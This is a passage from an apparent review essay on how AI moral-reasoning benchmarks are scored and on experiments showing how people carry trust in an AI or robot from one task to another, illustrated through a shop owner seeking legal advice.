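All five models agreed on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios. Madur describes agreement on the other 21 as close to chance, but that group excludes every unanimous case, and the reported average implies that only one model dissented in about 15 of them. The models therefore agreed more than this description suggests. Their agreement is still weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same moral mistakes.

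In a stricter test, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (*Incoherent by Design?*, 2026) told three small models to follow one moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and asked each model three related questions about a situation. They translated the answers into formal logic, with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. In the worst case, 78% of the pairs were contradictory. However, the questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may be justified, and much larger models may do better.

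Agreement with experts is another possible measure, but the result depends on how agreement is defined. If a model rates every action two points more harshly than an expert panel does, its ratings correlate perfectly with the panel's but never match them. The panel's authority is also in question, since philosophers disagree about ethics in ways that a vote can't resolve.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study in which an AI model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Such ratings may mostly reflect clear and confident writing rather than expertise.

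### Marking the reasons instead of the verdict

Because good philosophers can defend opposite verdicts, some researchers grade an AI's reasoning instead of its verdict. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 moral philosophy experts to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. An answer gains points for considerations the experts thought it should include, such as the interests of someone the user forgot to mention, and loses points for harmful advice. In a check on 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for both conclusions, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). The researchers wanted this result, but it also means that a high score can't show which verdict is right.

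The models met 72% to 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 27% to 65% of those for weighing considerations against each other. Scores on the benchmark had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, code and general reasoning (from −0.245 to 0.216). If that held in general, a model's skill at mathematics would not indicate how well it reasons about moral questions.

The evidence for such a strong conclusion is weak. The results cover only 14 models, so a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. Chiu and colleagues also scored the models' working notes instead of their final answers. Longer notes tend to meet more criteria, and some companies release only summaries of their models' notes. Some of the variation in scores may therefore come from how much each company released.

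Zhu and Lazar challenged the low scores, first by asking models to write marking criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. Criteria by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89% of what the philosophers' lists contained, whereas its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored 71. So the model could identify many considerations that it left out when giving advice. This is only partly reassuring for a user, who gets the ordinary answer unless she knows to ask for more.

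The researchers then used AI models to rewrite 44% of the philosophers' criteria, on the grounds that these criteria were too specific and broke the benchmark's rules. Some required several things at once, such as a solution that was both "suitable" and "humane". With the new wording, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although the models' answers hadn't changed. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models being scored. Philosophers working independently might have rewritten fewer criteria, or made the new wording less generous.

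Whichever version is fairer, an 18-point difference from wording alone makes it hard to say how good these models are at moral reasoning. The new criteria also barely separated strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either moral reasoning of this kind doesn't take a large model, or the test is now too easy to show the difference. Zhu and Lazar also point out that no people have taken the test, so neither 71 nor 89 shows whether the models reason better or worse than people do.

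### What has been tested in each field

The newest models in the history and ethics tests, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are weaker than the current best models, so the results below may understate what the best assistants can do. The figures use different scales, so they can't be compared.

| Field | Best recent result | Date | Checkable part | Untested part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History at school level | 96.6% on the Polish exam (Trzoss and colleagues) | August 2026 | Names, dates and the order of events | Whether an essay argues for the right conclusion |
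| Historical research | 28 out of 100 on three tasks (Gao and colleagues) | April 2026 | Terms and documented facts | Highly contested questions, including many about causes |
| Law | Top three models tied; 65% for the best specialist model (*LexRubric*) | June 2026 | Citations and the content of the law | Advice to people who don't know which facts matter |
| News and policy | Problems in 45% of news answers (DW) | October 2025 | Reported facts, quotations and short-term forecasts | Long-term effects of a policy and whether they are worth the cost |
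| Ethics, consistency | Same verdict on 9 or 10 of 10 reworded pairs (Madur) | May 2026 | Whether the verdict stays the same | Whether the verdict is right |
| Ethics, reasons | 75 out of 100 with the original criteria, 92 with the rewritten ones (Zhu and Lazar) | June 2026 | Which considerations an answer mentions | How much weight each consideration deserves |

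## Experiments in which people use one system for several tasks

It takes experiments on people to find out whether a shop owner believes an AI assistant's legal answer because the same assistant repaired her invoicing program. Tests of AI models can measure how often such answers are wrong, but not why she believes them. The most direct experiment would show participants an AI system succeeding at mathematics or code and then measure how far they defer to it on law, history or values. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiments use robots, trivia questions and travel plans.

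### Watching a robot do something else

For *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) recruited 32 people (average age 24) through online advertisements and flyers on a university campus. The researchers ran the same experiment in two settings. In one, a real robot with an arm picked up objects and moved around a laboratory furnished like a studio apartment. In the other, participants sat in a virtual reality simulation of a self-driving car, viewed through a headset, as it parked, merged into traffic and crossed junctions.

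Each setting had 12 tasks. Participants first sorted these by category and difficulty, so the groups reflected their own view of which tasks were alike. They then rated, on a 7-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the robot could succeed at each of three tasks. Next they watched the robot attempt two tasks from a single group, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were mild, such as missing the object it was reaching for or driving to the wrong place. Finally, participants rated the same three tasks again.

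In the household setting, after people watched the robot do a task, their trust in it for that task and for another in the same category differed by only 0.28 points. The difference was 1.78 points when the other task came from the other category. People who had watched the robot pick up a bottle therefore trusted it about equally to pick up a can, but their trust in it to find the door was quite different. The demonstrations also changed trust ratings more within a category than across categories. The driving results were similar.

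Soh and colleagues report that ratings changed even for tasks in the other category, and they conclude that some trust transfers between categories. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they measure change as the absolute difference between two ratings. A participant who answers 5 and later 4 for no particular reason adds to the average, so it would be above zero even if the demonstrations had no effect. A group that rated the tasks twice without watching the robot would have shown how much ratings vary on their own. The comparison between categories is more reliable, because random variation should affect both about equally.

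Task difficulty also affected how much trust transferred. After a successful demonstration in the driving setting, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the observed task by 1.25 points, and trust in a harder task differed by 2.43. People who saw the car manage a difficult manoeuvre expected it to manage an easy one, but not the reverse. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

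Many people probably think research mathematics is harder than a question about a contract clause, so they might assume that a system that can do the mathematics can also handle the clause. The robot experiment can't confirm that people make this assumption. Moving from mathematics to law changes both the difficulty and the category of the task, and none of the rated tasks differed from the demonstrated ones in both ways.

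Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their general trust in the robot. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. If the shop owner is asked how much she trusts her assistant in general, her answer might therefore reflect her trust in its code much more than her trust in its legal advice.

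### A model of trust based on similarity

Most earlier models of trust in robots gave each robot a single number, which rose when it succeeded and fell when it failed. Soh and colleagues replaced the number with a function that gives each task its own level of trust. Their method turns the English description of a task, such as picking up a glass cup, into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. In one version of the model, the similarity of two tasks x and x′ is

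$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-(x-x')^{\top}M\,(x-x')\big)$$

Here x − x′ is the difference between the two lists, and M is a matrix that sets how much each part of the difference counts. The researchers fit M to people's trust ratings, so the formula reflects which tasks people treat as alike. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as their lists differ more.

The model keeps a hidden score for every task. When a person watches the robot attempt a first task, x₁, the score of every other task moves in proportion to its similarity to x₁:

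$$\Delta\mu(x)=\gamma\,k(x,x_1)$$

The number γ is positive after a success and negative after a failure. A standard curve then converts each score into a level of trust between 0 and 1.

Suppose a person starts at 50% for every task, and one success raises the score of the observed task by 1. If the model assigns equal uncertainty to all the tasks, trust in the observed task rises to about 84%. Trust rises to 79% for a task with a similarity of 0.8 to the observed task, and to only 54% for one with a similarity of 0.1. These inputs are illustrative.

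Similarity between tasks is the same in both directions, so by itself it can't explain why success at a hard task counts for more than success at an easy one. Soh and colleagues addressed this by letting the model's initial trust be lower for tasks that look difficult, so that it takes more evidence to raise. They also built a version based on a neural network that retains information from earlier demonstrations, and a hybrid of the two. All three predicted trust better than the existing models they tested, both for new tasks and for new people.

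The similarity k plays much the same role as the correlation ρ in the probability model of code and law, but ρ describes how AI systems perform and k describes how people think. A user transfers too much trust when she thinks two tasks are more closely related than they are in the systems' performance. Picking up a cup is obviously different from crossing a room, but a repaired program and a legal opinion both arrive as text in the same chat window, in the same confident tone, which might make them seem more alike than they are. The robot experiment doesn't test whether a shared format has this effect.

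### Bets on mathematics and trivia

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, included mathematics but studied how people lose trust rather than how they gain it. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and the AI's stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up and had to rely on the stated confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was normally a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong.

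In the first experiment, one group saw ten normal questions and then five wrong answers with at least 70% confidence. The group then bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal questions, and its bets stayed low through the 45 normal questions that followed. Five correct answers with low confidence lowered bets less.

The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no statistically significant effect on bets. Three lowered bets by 0.8 cents, five by 1.4 and nine by 0.9, so the reduction did not keep growing with the number of errors.

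In their experiment on transfer, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics questions with trivia and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, where nothing had changed. The researchers combined the cases where the AI was wrong on mathematics with those where it was wrong on trivia, so the results don't show how far distrust spreads from mathematics in particular.

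Participants could bet up to 10 cents that an answer was right or that it was wrong, so a low bet doesn't necessarily mean that they distrusted the answer. The falling bets show that people became less sure they could tell right answers from wrong ones, presumably because they no longer trusted the system's stated confidence. That loss of trust concerns the stated confidence more than the system as a whole.

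This reaction may also have been reasonable. The same kind of confidence figure accompanied both types of question, so finding it misleading in mathematics was a good reason to doubt it in trivia. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this inference can fail in real products, which may send different questions to different specialised models. A user who can't see which model answered can't tell whether an error in one field is a reason to expect errors in another.

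The experiment also doesn't show how far trust spreads after success. Even if confident errors in mathematics lower bets on trivia by half a cent, a run of correct mathematics answers might raise them by as much, by less or not at all. The shop owner's case depends on the effect of correct answers. Participants also had help keeping the fields apart that she lacks: every question was labelled by type, and they saw the right answer a moment after each bet.

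### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

A larger and more recent experiment did measure trust after good performance as well as bad. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used one simulated assistant for three tasks. The assistant checked sentences for grammatical errors with 30% accuracy, planned one-day trips with 60% accuracy, and answered questions about pictures with 90% accuracy. Its 30% accuracy on grammar is worse than guessing, because the task was only to say whether a sentence was correct. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and registered their analysis in advance.

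Each task had ten rounds, for a total of 7,200. Before the first round, participants estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time, from 0 to 100 (their opening belief). In every round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the right answer and gave a new estimate. The estimate after the tenth round is their closing belief.

When people's closing belief on one task was 10 points higher, their opening belief on the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people form a general impression of an assistant and apply it to unrelated tasks.

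They also tested how fast people learn within a task. Before starting, participants said what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. The gap between the two estimates shows how firmly someone holds a belief. A gap of 10 points, for instance, implies a starting belief with the weight of 9 observations. The correct Bayesian change in belief after answer t is then

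$$\Delta b_t^{\text{Bayes}}=\frac{f_t-m_{t-1}}{n_0+t}$$

where f_t is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m_{t−1} is the Bayesian estimate just before it, and n₀ is the weight of the starting belief. Someone who starts at 70% with a weight of 9 and sees a wrong answer should drop by 7 points, to 63%. Participants moved only about half as far as the formula requires, which in this case means stopping at about 66%.

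Because n₀ comes from each person's own predictions, the result means people changed their minds about half as much as they had predicted. Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall. Some hypothetical estimates made no sense, such as a lower belief after a right answer, and only 3,430 updates met the strictest quality rules. Random error in the remaining estimates would also pull the measured rate below the true one. But looser rules, which kept up to 6,560 updates, gave almost the same rate, between 0.47 and 0.49.

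Participants' beliefs adjusted this slowly even though they saw the truth after every round. The shop owner rarely learns whether a legal answer was right, so may keep a mistaken first impression for a very long time.

### Carry-over or a trusting nature

The figure of 3 to 4 points may reflect lasting differences between participants rather than transfer of trust between tasks. Participants who are enthusiastic about computers will tend to start and finish each task with higher beliefs than participants who are suspicious of them. High beliefs at the end of one task would then go with high beliefs at the start of the next, even if nothing about the first task affected the second.

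The main analysis partly adjusts for such differences, but it assumes that how trusting people are in general is unrelated to their closing beliefs, which is unlikely. Biswas and colleagues also checked whether AI literacy or a liking for hard thinking could explain the result, and the coefficient barely changed. That check left out the questionnaire on general tendency to trust automation, the strongest predictor of opening beliefs. Each extra point on its 5-point scale went with an opening belief 8.4 points higher.

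Two estimates in the paper's appendix deal with the problem better. One compares each participant only with herself, to test whether she started a task with a higher belief when she had finished the previous one with a higher belief. The other uses the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task instead of participants' beliefs about it.

| What the analysis compares | Coefficient | Effect of 10 more points on the next opening belief |
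|---|---|---|
| Closing beliefs, everyone pooled | 0.432 | 4.3 points |
| Closing beliefs, with some allowance for differences between people | 0.296 | 3.0 points |
| Closing beliefs, within the same person | 0.041 | 0.4 points, not significant |
| Actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.088 | 0.9 points |

The within-person estimate is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.14. If it is right, most of the headline figure comes from some people trusting everything more than others do. The paper's main text doesn't discuss this estimate.

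The accuracy estimate is the best evidence that some trust does carry over. Differences in how trusting people are can't explain it, because each person's first task was assigned at random. The assistant got 90% right on the picture questions and 30% right on the grammar task. Seeing that 60-point difference in accuracy had a modest effect: people who planned trips straight after the picture questions had an opening belief about 5 points higher than those who planned them straight after the grammar task, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8.

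A rough calculation makes this result comparable with the paper's main result. The paper's other coefficients imply that closing beliefs were about 33 points higher after the picture questions than after the grammar task. If that difference produced 5 points of carry-over, then 10 points of belief would produce about 1.6, roughly half of what the main analysis suggests.

Both of the lower estimates may be too low, though. The within-person comparison has only two observations per person, one for the second task and one for the third. Suppose a participant's opening belief on the second task is 10 points too high by chance. Because she updates slowly, her closing belief on that task will probably be somewhat too high as well. Her opening belief will then appear to fall between the second task and the third, despite the higher closing belief in between, and this masks some of any real carry-over.

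The accuracy estimate also has a weakness, because it combines second and third tasks. By the third task, everyone has already used the assistant for both of the other tasks, so people differ only in which they did more recently. If impressions last longer than one task, comparing these people will reveal little. The second task gives a cleaner test, because about half of the roughly 80 people who planned trips second had seen only the good performance and half only the bad. The paper doesn't give a separate estimate for second tasks.

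The assistant was also always good with pictures and bad at grammar, so the effect of its accuracy on the previous task can't be separated from the effect of the kind of task. Answering questions about photographs may impress people more than checking commas does, even at the same accuracy. Separating the two effects would require giving half the participants an assistant that is good at grammar and bad with pictures.

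Participants let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. The estimated link is fairly weak. Raising a participant's initial belief in the assistant's accuracy by 5 points would raise the chance of letting it answer from 50% to about 52%. Carry-over of this size would barely change behaviour in a single round, but it could add up over the millions of questions people ask AI assistants.

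Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. But accuracy on one task is usually some evidence about accuracy on another, as the probability model of code and law showed. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories. If that correlation applied to these tasks, a rational user would carry over more than 3 points in 10. So even taken at face value, the headline figure doesn't show that people transfer too much trust, and they may transfer too little.

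All three tasks had answers that the researchers could check, and participants saw those answers immediately. Biswas and colleagues call for experiments on tasks where correctness is subjective or unverifiable and users have to decide whether to verify anything.

### Errors in a field the user knows

A shop owner is more likely to notice an AI's mistakes about running a shop than its mistakes about contract law. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) studied this difference in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants made predictions with an AI's help in their own field of expertise and in another, complementary field. They systematically violated choice independence, meaning that they let the AI's performance on one task affect whether they used it for an unrelated one.

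Whether participants relied on the AI more or less depended on where it failed. When it was better than them in their own field but made systematic errors in the other, they relied on it less in their own field, where they should have used it. When it was better than them in the other field but made systematic errors in their own, they rightly relied on it more in the other field.

The first result fits the idea that people form a general impression of an AI, which errors on any task can damage. The second doesn't, because a damaged general impression would have made people rely on the AI less for every task. People who see an AI fail at something they do well may instead start dividing the work, keeping their own subject and leaving the rest to the AI. This was sensible in the experiment because the AI was better at the rest. But a shop owner who catches her AI assistant misjudging next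 month's stock could do the same and hand over her legal questions, with no evidence that it is any better at law.

*Mind the Gap!* (2025), from the same research group, applies the idea of choice independence to writing assistants that people use in several languages. The output can be worse in one language than in another, and users can overlook this difference, although the task and the tool look identical.

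### From one system to all of them

People's trust in one system sometimes affects their trust in others. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which people used several algorithms for forecasts and sorting tasks. After one algorithm performed badly, participants were less willing to use the others, even though they were unrelated to it.

Moral judgements can spread in a similar way. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments on what people think of AI in general after a single AI behaves badly. The first compared a chatbot with a human personal assistant. According to Biswas and colleagues, participants who saw one AI cause harm extended their distrust to AI systems as a group more than those who saw one person cause harm extended theirs to people as a group. *The AI Double Standard* suggests that people may find it harder to tell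 AIs apart than to tell people apart.

These experiments concern blame and bad performance, so they don't show whether one company's success in a mathematics competition makes people trust every chatbot. But they raise a problem for studies that compare a user's trust in one assistant before and after a demonstration. If the demonstration changes what participants think of AI as a whole, some of the change in their trust isn't specific to that assistant. Asking participants about a second assistant as well would show how much of the change is general.

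### Trust that differs from task to task

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Biswas and colleagues. They argue that people set their trust in an AI agent separately for each task. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students had it find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit.

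Students trusted the agent least with the email to a professor, at 3.10 on a 5-point scale, and most strongly wanted it to ask permission before that task, at 4.65. Such an email is visible to someone else and can't be taken back. The assignment check had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction, perhaps because students could verify the result.

This doesn't rule out carry-over, because trust in two tasks can differ in level and still rise and fall together. Soh and colleagues' participants trusted the robot to different degrees on different tasks, but the demonstrations also affected their ratings of similar tasks. Pochampally and colleagues varied the stakes, privacy and reversibility of the tasks. To test for carry-over, they would have had to make the agent succeed at one task for some students and fail at it for others, then compare the two groups' trust on the next task.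 Their participants were 20 computer science students, so the averages also may not hold for the general public.

The low rating for the email may not reflect doubts about the agent's competence, because students regretted letting it act without showing them a preview even when they rated the result a success. They were willing to give it much more freedom when it only offered advice.

A legal answer is advice in this sense. It doesn't send or delete anything, so it may not trigger the caution that the email did. But if the shop owner cancels her contract because of it, the cancellation may be just as hard to undo.

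## Experiments on what people infer from a single answer

When the shop owner asks about her contract, the repaired program may be the only work she has seen from the assistant. Biswas and colleagues measured what people carry over after ten rounds of a task, but people can also form expectations after one answer.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people follow in such cases the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that f will get another question, x, right. Here x′ is the broken program and x is the contract question. If seeing the repair changes the owner's belief about the legal answer, she has generalized from code to law.

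### How a better model can do worse

These beliefs affect how well a model performs in practice, because people use them to decide what to ask it. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, but in everyday use the mix of questions depends on what people think the model can do:

$$\text{performance in use}=\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here h(x | f) is the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, but it may also lead people to ask more questions that it can't answer.

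Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. The second model therefore scores at least as high as the first on any fixed test. But suppose a user correctly uses the first model only for arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics. If she has ten questions of each kind, she gives the first model ten and it gets them all right. She gives the second all thirty and it gets twenty right, so its accuracy in use is 67%.

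The second model has given her ten extra right answers along with ten wrong ones. She is better off with it if mistakes do little harm, but worse off if each one could end in court.

Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can occur with almost any pair of models where one correctly answers every question the other does. The proof assumes a user who asks the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show how often real users choose this badly.

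### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues studied real beliefs through an online survey. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks that covered subjects such as mathematics, law, literature and logic puzzles.

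For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in later rounds of the survey. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom would probably not affect beliefs about arithmetic.

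Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a belief change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Both figures may be too high, since BERT was trained on a survey designed to include extra belief changes. The difference suggests that people change their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. This can be reasonable, because someone who already expects a right answer learns little from getting one.

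Many question pairs produced no change in belief, which is evidence against the idea that any success makes people trust a model more on everything. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, read the survey as showing that people generalize from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature. Vafa and colleagues contrast physics with Japanese literature, but only as an illustration. Their breakdowns by subject show how well BERT predicted belief changes, not how often beliefs changed. They released the survey data, so other researchers could check how often a right answer in mathematics raised people's trust in an answer about law.

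### Trust in strong and weak models

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. If a person gives a model a chance b of being right, the score for that question is

$$\ell_\alpha=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The number α is the weight on wrong answers, and it corresponds to a threshold of α/(1 + α) for using the model. With α at 1, a person uses the model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. With α at 99, she must be 99% confident.

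| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%, where the much smaller Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

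The evidence for this is weak because the gap at 99% is only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the scores have no margins of error. At that threshold, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so the scores mean roughly that people would give GPT-4 a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed, and Alpaca a 61% chance on the questions it failed.

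A strong model can also score badly at the 99% threshold even when its user's beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose she knows how accurate a model is on average but can't tell which questions it will fail. She should give every answer a 90% chance of being correct if the model is right 90% of the time, and a 40% chance if it is right 40% of the time. At the 99% threshold, the first model would score 0.17 and the second 0.60. The researchers got similar results with a second scoring method, but that method also puts most of the weight on wrong answers.

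In one case, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered that David Hume based morality on sympathy, and people who saw this became more confident that it would get a question of moral judgement right. That question described a man who stabs someone in the heart and a parent who takes away his son's games for skipping school, and the model had to say which of them does something clearly wrong. It answered incorrectly. Recalling what Hume wrote doesn't show that a model can apply moral ideas to a new situation. The model may also have failed because it had to judge two stories at once.

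Vafa and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The case also depends on a moral question that nearly everyone would answer the same way, unlike the question of whether a city should cap rents.

All eight models are now far out of date. BERT estimated the beliefs used in the comparison, since respondents judged an unnamed model and never used GPT-4 or Alpaca themselves. Respondents saw only one answer before making each new estimate, whereas the shop owner may have watched her assistant fix dozens of programs. Vafa and colleagues suggest that Bayes' rule could combine the effects of several answers under certain assumptions, but they haven't tested this.

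### Judging AI by what people find hard

People may misjudge AI because they apply rules that work for judging other people. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues showed respondents answers from people and language models without saying which were which. When an answer came from a person, the more confident respondents were that the person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. For language models, the link between respondents' confidence and the models' accuracy was less clear.

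Dreyfuss and Raux offer an explanation that they call human projection, which means assuming that tasks people find hard are also hard for AI. They write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

$$\tilde\delta_A=\lambda\,\delta_H+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

where δ_H is the task's difficulty for people, δ_A is its real difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection. At λ = 1, the person judges entirely by human difficulty.

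Projection affects what people learn from an answer. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 10%. A teacher who initially thinks her student is equally likely to be either kind should be 86% confident that the student is strong after seeing a hard problem solved, but only 52% confident after an easy one. Her confidence should fall to 17% if the student fails an easy problem, but only to 31% if the student fails a hard one. Someone who reasons about AI in the same way will be very impressed when it solves a hard problem and very put off when it fails an easy one.

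Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants expected it to do worse on harder problems, giving it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest and 65% for the hardest.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and gave a new estimate for a different, difficult problem. The fitted results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised their estimates about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. As expected, a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates more than a failure on a hard one, but the difference was smaller, at about 5 points.

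A user who projects human difficulty onto AI might see a solved research problem as a sign of great general intelligence, and so expect the same system to handle a contract clause. Like the robot experiment, this one doesn't test the step from mathematics to law, because participants moved only from one mathematics problem to another. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that many people wouldn't connect the two subjects at all.

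It can be reasonable to be more impressed when a model solves a hard problem than when it solves an easy one. ChatGPT 3.5 did about equally well on both, but that result covers only one model. Almost any current model can do school arithmetic, and far fewer can solve research problems, so solving one is evidence that a model is among the strongest. A user would be wrong, though, to take it as proof that the model can do everything people find easier.

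### Using AI for everything or nothing

Someone who ranks people and AI on a single scale of ability sees no reason to divide work between them, because if the AI beats people at hard problems, she expects it to beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a person who fully projects human difficulty onto AI will eventually use it for everything or for nothing, even when splitting the work would give better results.

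The experiment used problems on which people did better at easy problems (78% against the AI's 66%) and the AI did better at hard ones (66% against 23%). Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, saw whether each choice succeeded, and then decided whether a person or the AI should handle a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems. For one group, the AI was named Morgan and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group saw a "black box" described without any human features.

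In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group did, compared with 73% of the black-box group. These figures come from just 117 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box group was also less likely to give the AI every problem, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think participants in that sample misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

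Most people in the Morgan group did divide the work, so they weren't projecting fully. Giving the AI every problem was also only a small mistake. On the final 20 problems, it would average about 13.2 right answers, compared with 14.4 for the best division and 10.1 for using no AI. The shop owner could fare much worse if her assistant is far less accurate than a lawyer.

### Mistakes that no person would make

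Dreyfuss and Raux also studied advice from Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions from a collection of answers that people have checked. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as unhelpful as advice on the best baby food. The baby food advice is much stranger, though, because a person might more easily mishear the question as one about installation.

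Researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw fairly reasonable mistakes and the other half saw strange ones, though other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the strange-mistakes group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the reasonable-mistakes group (about 15) went on to use the chatbot.

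Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants read too much into the strange mistakes, since parents find most of Dewey's answers very useful. But a study of one chatbot can't show whether chatbots that make stranger mistakes are also less accurate in general. If they are, some of the extra distrust was justified.

The same tendency could make bad legal advice harder to notice. If an assistant misread a clause the way a tired lawyer might, the shop owner would lose less trust in it than if it had answered with a recipe, even if both answers were equally useless to her.

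### From one AI to others

*The AI Double Standard* found that blame can also spread from one AI to others. In its first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant at work that either deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind or installed ordinary software. Those who read about the harmful act gave lower moral ratings to the assistant and to all assistants of the same kind, chatbot or human. The effect on the wider group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

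In the second experiment, with 684 people, one AI's bad behaviour lowered ratings of AIs in general, but one person's did not lower ratings of humans in general. This difference appeared only in that experiment, where the assistant had a name and the groups were much broader.

These ratings concern morality, so they don't show whether people also thought other AIs were less competent. Longoni and colleagues, cited in *The AI Double Standard*, come closer to answering that. In 13 experiments on decisions about government welfare programmes, they found that one AI's failure affected people's views of other AIs more than one person's failure affected their views of other people. All these studies concern how something bad that one AI did lowers people's opinion of other AIs.

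### From shared politics to unrelated skills

People also carry judgements about one another from one field to another. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked participants to learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". Participants also gave their views on political statements and saw answers from four computer programs presented as other people. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, which is no better than guessing.

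After seeing the correct answers, participants rated each source's skill with shapes. They then chose which sources to consult on new shapes. These are the results for the 97 people in the first experiment:

| Source | Rated skill with shapes (0 to 100) | Share of choices |
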